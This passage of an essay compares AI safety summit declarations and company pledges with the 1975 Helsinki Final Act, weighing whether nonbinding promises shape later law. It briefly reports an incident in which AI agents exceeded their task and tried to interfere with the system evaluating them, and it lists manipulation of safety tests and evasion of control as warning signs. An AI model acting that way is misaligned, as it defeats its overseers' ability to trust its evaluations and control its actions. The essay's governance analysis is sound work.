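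The summits turned to other subjects, and governments used the word "safety" less. Britain's renamed institute put more weight on crime and national security. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose mission stressed American competitiveness and threats from foreign models. The international network dropped "safety" from its name that December.

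The testing itself continued. By 2026 the American centre was helping to measure how far Chinese models trailed American ones. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at three to eight months. In June South Korea's institute agreed with OpenAI to develop methods of evaluating AI security, including for the Korean language. Its government was the fourth to reach such an agreement with the company, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan, according to IANS' *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The institutes have staff, budgets and working relations with the companies, and they may prove a more lasting result of the early summits than any declaration.

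At Bletchley, governments also backed a scientific review of the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to endorse the second.

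Bengio's team reviews research for the International AI Safety Report but does not judge whether governments or companies have kept their promises. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence before each summit, so a minister who has received it can no longer plausibly claim that nobody raised the subject.

### Do voluntary promises delay law?

Critics say that pledges let politicians look active while they put off binding rules. Recent events in the United States fit this criticism well. In late September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised better internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball describes it as a stopgap for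 federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

AI companies keep making new safety pledges. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several companies had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", two months after King Charles invited people to discuss AI at a Scottish country house. Anthropic and OpenAI have now signed at least five sets of safety promises since 2023, which suggests that the first four did not settle the matter.

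Defenders reply that the promises were always meant to be temporary. The companies that signed the 2023 White House text said they intended to follow it until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises and added that formal regulation would have to back them up. Since then, the EU has finished its code, California and New York have passed their laws, and South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, has adopted a comprehensive AI statute. The frameworks probably made regulation easier, because a company that has already published one can hardly tell legislators that doing so is impossible.

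The defenders generally have the stronger argument. In Washington, the main obstacles to legislation are a president who opposes it and a Congress that cannot agree on it, and both would exist without any pledge. But a pledge is useful to a government that does not want to act, because it gives the government something to announce.

Britain fits the defenders' argument less well. Its government convened the first summit, co-hosted the second and built the first safety institute. A new government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but a year later it had not done so, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025). The sixty parliamentarians who thought Google had broken its promise had no British law to cite.

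## Does the analogy between Helsinki and the AI summits hold?

The AI declarations are unlikely to have an effect like that of the Final Act's human-rights clauses, because they give hardly anyone a personal grievance to pursue, neither of the leading AI powers is well placed to lecture the other, and an effect as slow as Helsinki's could come after the harm it was supposed to prevent. They have more in common with the Final Act's less famous rules on announcing military exercises. They could also help officials who later want to act and need a text quickly.

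### The case for patience

The Bletchley Declaration is three years and one month old. When the Final Act was that age, in September 1978, the Belgrade meeting had ended with almost no results, Soviet courts had convicted Orlov, Ginzburg and Shcharansky, and the monitoring groups had lost about a third of their members. Bond recalls that many in the West had seen the agreement from the start as a Soviet victory in return for unenforceable promises. A fair-minded observer that autumn would probably have called the Final Act a failure.

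An optimist about the AI summits could build on this as follows:

1. Governments and companies have accepted in public that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that its developers must control the danger.
2. Employees, researchers, legislators and campaigners can quote those words back at them.
3. Foreign governments and customers can add pressure.
4. One day somebody in power will want to act, and it will help that earlier leaders have already agreed in principle.

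Each step has a counterpart between 1975 and 1989, and none requires the signatories to have been sincere.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers usually look for precedents in bodies that deal with nuclear inspection, civil aviation or climate science. The closest published comparison, Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), concerns Cold War military agreements rather than human rights.

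The comparison with September 1978 is only weak evidence that the AI declarations will matter. Suppose that 2% of declarations like these eventually matter a great deal, and that 90% of those look like failures after three years, compared with 99% of the rest. A declaration that looks like a failure after three years then has about a 1.8% chance of mattering. The early disappointment has hardly lowered the odds, but they were low to begin with. An optimist has to show that the AI texts share the features that helped at Helsinki.

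### People who could use the texts

Many of the people who used the Final Act had suffered the violations themselves, whereas the companies' promises at Seoul mostly concern a risk of future harm shared by everybody. No one can yet claim that an intolerable risk has injured them, and if the worst risks come true, people may have no opportunity to complain.

Employees of AI laboratories are the nearest equivalent to the Helsinki monitors. They see test results that outsiders don't, and they are much safer than Orlov was, since a laboratory can dismiss them but cannot send them to a camp. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for "pacing the frontier". *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*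 (Wagman, 2026) describes both events. The timing does not show that the resignation influenced Amodei, who gave other reasons, including an incident in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

A resignation like Coxon's can make news without any summit text. People in open societies are free to criticise AI companies, so an official promise helps them less than it helped Soviet citizens, who needed their government's own words as cover, but it still helps. When the sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises, their complaint was more pointed than a general charge of carelessness, and Google felt obliged to answer.

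Political cover might matter more in China, whose government endorsed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. A Chinese researcher worried about a Chinese model could quote them without sounding like a dissident, because AI safety is a much less dangerous subject there than competitive elections. This may be the most promising part of the analogy. But the researcher could also quote domestic safety commitments, which DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

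Some people already have a personal grievance about AI, such as a worker who lost a job because of a faulty automated assessment. The summit texts mention their rights. In the Paris statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, governments said they wanted AI to be "human rights based". But in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, Amnesty International complained that the Bletchley Declaration paid "mere lip service" to human rights because the signatories left out their existing duties under international law.

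A good lawyer would cite those existing duties first, as the drafters of Charter 77 cited the UN covenants. *The Helsinki Final Act at Fifty* (Friesendorf 2025) similarly argues that the Final Act is not the strongest tool for condemning Russian repression today, because UN obligations are more comprehensive and more legally binding.

### Who would press from outside

The Western governments that complained about political prisoners in the 1970s largely met the standard themselves. They controlled credit and technology that the East wanted, and they lost nothing if an Eastern government treated its citizens better. The United States and China, by contrast, are each building the kind of system that worries the other. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan's instruction to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

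Reciprocity therefore matters more for AI than for human rights. If Washington thinks Beijing is secretly breaking a promise to hold back, it has a strong reason to break its own. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. An AI promise between rivals needs better checking than a human-rights promise, but the AI summit texts provide less of it than the Final Act did.

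Advanced chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer in exchange. But on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to them, including access that Chinese companies rent through data centres abroad. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. If so, chips will become less useful to Washington in negotiations. Poland, by contrast, depended on Western creditors throughout the 1980s.

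Several analysts advise against linkage in any case. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular meetings of technical experts in which neither side trades concessions. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest so that existential risks do not become bargaining chips (Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). They may be right that this is the only way to keep the talks going, but Western governments got most of their concessions at Madrid and Vienna through linkage, and talks without it are unlikely to produce similar ones.

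Outside pressure is more likely to work on companies than on the American or Chinese government. A large developer needs customers, staff and investors in many countries, and the European Union can fine it. A group of middle powers could do for AI what the West European delegations did for human rights in 1975, when the American government had little interest in the subject. France, Canada, Britain and Japan have already signed the Paris Call together. They would have the advantage of largely meeting the standard themselves. American and Chinese companies would point out that this is partly because these countries have few frontier laboratories.

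### Promises between competitors

A serious objection to comparing an AI promise with Principle VII is that a communist government could release its political prisoners without weakening its army, while a company or country that holds back a powerful model may fall behind a rival and never catch up. However, the Final Act also contained promises between military competitors, and some of those worked quite quickly.

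Basket I required governments to announce large military exercises, and in January 1976 the Soviet Union gave exactly the 21 days' notice it had promised. Both alliances benefited from knowing that the other side's tank movements were only exercises. Lonergan also classes the new American and Chinese plans for an AI dialogue and an incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy between rivals and the danger of accidental escalation. She notes that the plans would not restrain innovation in either country or alter the balance between them, and that they include no means of verification. A promise to warn a rival about an activity is easier to keep than a promise to stop it, because the government gives up much less.

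The exercise rule also specified numbers of troops, days and kilometres. The latest agreement on military AI is much looser. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions", which could exclude much of what an army does in a war. "Involved" is vague too, since it could describe an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds. A 2024 agreement to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer.

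Promises between competitors can also lapse. In the mid-2010s the United States and China agreed to stop hacking each other. Elly Rostoum of CEPA doubts that the deal ever had teeth, and says any it had are "pretty much gone" (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues 2026, *AI Safety*). Helsinki's rule on military exercises was easier to check, because 25,000 soldiers are harder to hide than a hacker or a secret training run.

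Helsinki also differs from the AI summits in what the parties want. Fyodor Lukyanov, editor of Russia in Global Affairs, wrote on the Final Act's fiftieth anniversary that its principles had rested on a stable balance of power between NATO and the Warsaw Pact (Lukyanov 2025). Brezhnev signed to keep what the Soviet Union already had. In AI, each leading power hopes to shift the balance in its own favour, so it has less reason to accept rules that would preserve the current balance.

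If the incident channel between the United States and China prevents a crisis, that would be a success for nonbinding promises, but not a Helsinki effect, because private citizens would have no part in it.

### What Moscow and Beijing learned from Helsinki

Russian officials now describe the Helsinki effect as something the West planned. On the anniversary in August 2025, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov accused the West of having exploited the human-rights agenda "since day one" to create "a loyal fifth column" by financing supposedly independent organisations and media. In *The Helsinki Act's 50th anniversary* (Lavrov 2025), he adds that the West evidently intended the human-rights mechanisms as instruments of interference from the beginning. Lavrov credits Western governments with far too much foresight, since Kissinger admitted he had not read the Basket III papers. But what a government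 will sign next depends on what its leaders believe about the last agreement, even if they are wrong. According to the Swedish analyst Martin Kragh, President Putin saw Western demands for democracy and human rights as a cover for hard power (Kragh 2025).

Other Russians give calmer accounts. Anatoly Adamishin, a former Soviet deputy foreign minister, wrote in *Russia in Global Affairs* in 2005 that Soviet leaders had seen human rights as secondary, but that the subject then moved to the foreground. Lukyanov also thinks Moscow lost by the bargain, but he argues in *How Russia Can Learn From Helsinki* (2015) that the Helsinki process was not responsible for the fall of the Soviet Union, because the causes of that fall had been building up for a long time.

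Lavrov wants future talks on war and peace to go ahead without "artificially subjecting them to the economic, climate and humanitarian agendas". Thomas argues that Helsinki mattered because it put human rights on the same agenda as frontiers and credits, and Lavrov evidently wants to prevent that from happening again. Yet he still invokes the Final Act against Western governments, accusing them of breaking its principle on frontiers when they recognised Slovenia and Croatia.

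Chinese accounts of the Soviet collapse treat human-rights language as part of a much wider Western strategy, usually called "peaceful evolution". A text on Chinascope, for example, describes Nixon's diplomacy as an attempt to infiltrate the Soviet bloc with Western values. Under Xi, the party has shifted its explanation from the Soviet system's failings towards American support for liberal ideas, according to The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022). CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse* describes a party document from the early Xi years that warned of the dangers of media freedom, civil society and human rights.

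Li Shenming, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, uses Lavrov's phrase "fifth column". In *苏联亡党亡国的根本原因、教训与启示*, an essay on the causes and lessons of the Soviet collapse, he tells the party to watch for infiltration through cultural and economic exchange. A government that takes this advice will not sign anything like Principle VII's sentence on the individual's right "to know and act upon his rights". Some of the suspicion extends to AI. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

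But a promise about dangerous AI threatens the party less than a promise about citizens. Emily Otto, another CEPA fellow, thinks the two countries share an interest in controlling advanced AI, since either would try frantically to stop a self-improving system that was following imprecise instructions to a catastrophic result. Her colleague Kevin Allison expects little, because the two sides define risk differently and Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the party. These views are partly compatible, because a party preoccupied with control has its own reasons to accept limits on uncontrollable AI.

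China's leaders may also want recognition that only an agreement can give them. James Lewis, also of CEPA, says that Xi goes to these summits to reassert China's status as America's peer. Brezhnev wanted much the same recognition. In the earlier hypothetical, a leader who discounted the future at 10% a year signed even when he put the chance of the later harm at 20%. Governments that know the Helsinki story may therefore still sign, but they will probably demand more in return and prefer wording about technology. China could endorse "human rights based" AI in Paris because the phrase describes a kind of technology, not how a government treats people.

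### Fourteen years and three months

The Berlin Wall fell 14 years, 3 months and 8 days after the Helsinki ceremony. The same interval from the Bletchley Declaration ends on 9 February 2038.

Many people in AI expect the decisive changes to come much sooner. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. But Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than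 any human expert before 2029.

The table sets these dates beside the same points after the signing of the Final Act.

| Date | AI target or forecast | Same point after Helsinki |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The present | September 1978, two months after the trials of Ginzburg and Shcharansky |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | December 1979, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan |
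| Start of 2030 | Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts in every field | October 1981, two months before martial law in Poland |
| June 2033 | None | March 1985, when Gorbachev took power |
| February 2038 | None | November 1989, when the Berlin Wall fell |
| 2040 | Erdil's median for full automation | Between October 1991 and September 1992, around the end of the Soviet Union |

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these dates. Suppose that each year from now on, there is the same chance of reaching a point after which promises about AI no longer help. If the annual chance is 5%, the median date for reaching that point is 2040, the same as Erdil's median for full automation, and the probability that it still lies ahead in February 2038 is about 56%. If the annual chance is 20%, the median is early 2030, and that probability falls to about 8%.

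| Annual chance of passing the point | Median date | Chance that it still lies ahead in February 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2040 | 56% |
| 10% | Mid-2033 | 31% |
| 20% | Early 2030 | 8% |

A constant annual chance is a crude assumption, but any forecast with a median of 2040 would put the first result above half. Automated research is also not a catastrophe in itself, and a point of no return might come much later or never. Still, an effect that takes as long as Helsinki's would have little better than an even chance of arriving in time if AI progress is slow, and would very probably be late if it is fast.

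Delay matters more if the harm is permanent. Europe could wait for the Final Act to work because the Soviet system could still change, although the wait was terrible for people in the camps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction, which no later leader could reverse. Wagman argues more narrowly that it may be too late to intervene once a model can replicate by itself or evade control, so governments should agree in advance on early signs that would trigger a slowdown.

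One can reply that some effects of the Final Act came much sooner than others. Activists formed the first monitoring group within ten months of the signing, and delegates in Belgrade were discussing violations after a little over two years. Much of the remaining delay depended on how long three elderly Soviet leaders lived. California made parts of the Seoul promises law after only sixteen months. But other precedents took longer than Helsinki. McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, points out that governments took about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and bring it into force.

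Some of AI's harms are also gradual and at least partly reversible. Governments can repeal a surveillance programme, break up a monopoly or compensate workers years after the damage began. Even a delayed effect would be useful against these harms, and the Paris and New Delhi texts cover them more fully than they cover catastrophe. But violations of those texts are also the hardest to demonstrate.

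### Words for a crisis

A declaration that puts no gradual pressure on governments could still help later, by giving negotiators a text to start from if an accident or a new government creates demand for rules. Diplomats drafted the Charter of Paris in one summer because they could build on the Final Act.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a proposal for a binding agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development could proceed safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several other such proposals, along with the objection that governments will not ratify such a treaty in the short or medium term. Those who object recommend nonbinding resolutions, codes and standards instead. The two approaches can be compatible if negotiators can use language from the nonbinding texts in a later treaty.

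There is some evidence that wording gets reused in this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding international instrument on AI, but notes that the European Union took its legal definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are not binding. In September 2026 the Chinese government's account of the Washington summit included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. This is a small step from one nonbinding text to another, but it extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to AI as a whole.

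In a crisis such as an AI system escaping from a laboratory, however, officials would need more than a principle like "human control" to decide which training runs to stop. The ministers at Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds but did not set any. Wagman suggests signs that governments could agree on now, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual increases in computing power. With numbers attached, these would be the closest AI equivalent to the exercise rule's threshold of 25,000 troops.

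Shared testing methods would help too, because two governments that measure danger differently will disagree about whether an emergency has begun. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the planned dialogue would include an exchange of testing methods. The exchange attracted less attention than the alert channel but may be as useful.

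A crisis might not produce agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports the criticism that the world has no consensus on AI's risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. An AI accident might create such a consensus, or it might lead each government to blame the other and speed up its own AI development. A text that both governments have endorsed would make consensus a little more likely, mainly by helping officials who already favour it.

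### How declarations could do harm

A weak text can make a stronger one harder to reach. At a summit in The Hague in 2023, governments endorsed a nonbinding pledge that humans should remain responsible for decisions when armed forces use AI. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that its extra language "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". Her criticism is strongest if a binding treaty was achievable, which is doubtful. But officials have limited time, and negotiating the wording of a declaration uses some of it.

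Amnesty's complaint about Bletchley suggests a related danger, that governments used to discussing AI in terms of "context-appropriate transparency" may come to treat existing legal duties as optional. The Final Act tended to reinforce existing commitments. It referred to the Universal Declaration by name, and Czechoslovak dissidents later cited the Act as confirmation that the UN covenants were binding.

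Governments could also use the language of AI safety against their citizens, much as communist governments used the language of human rights. Lonergan notes that China sees AI partly as a risk to the regime and the party. According to the Chinese account of the September summit, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". A censor could cite that sentence when blocking a chatbot that discusses forbidden history, and Chinese officials would tell an American diplomat who objected that both presidents had agreed to it.

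The most direct danger is to people who believe the promises. The members of the Moscow Helsinki Group published their names and addresses, relying on an agreement that could not protect them, and most of them ended up in prison or exile. An AI researcher who reports a danger, relying on the Paris Call's promise to whistleblowers, risks losing their career and perhaps being sued. That is far less than prison or exile, but the mistake would be similar. The researcher should first check whether the country has passed a law protecting people who report such dangers.
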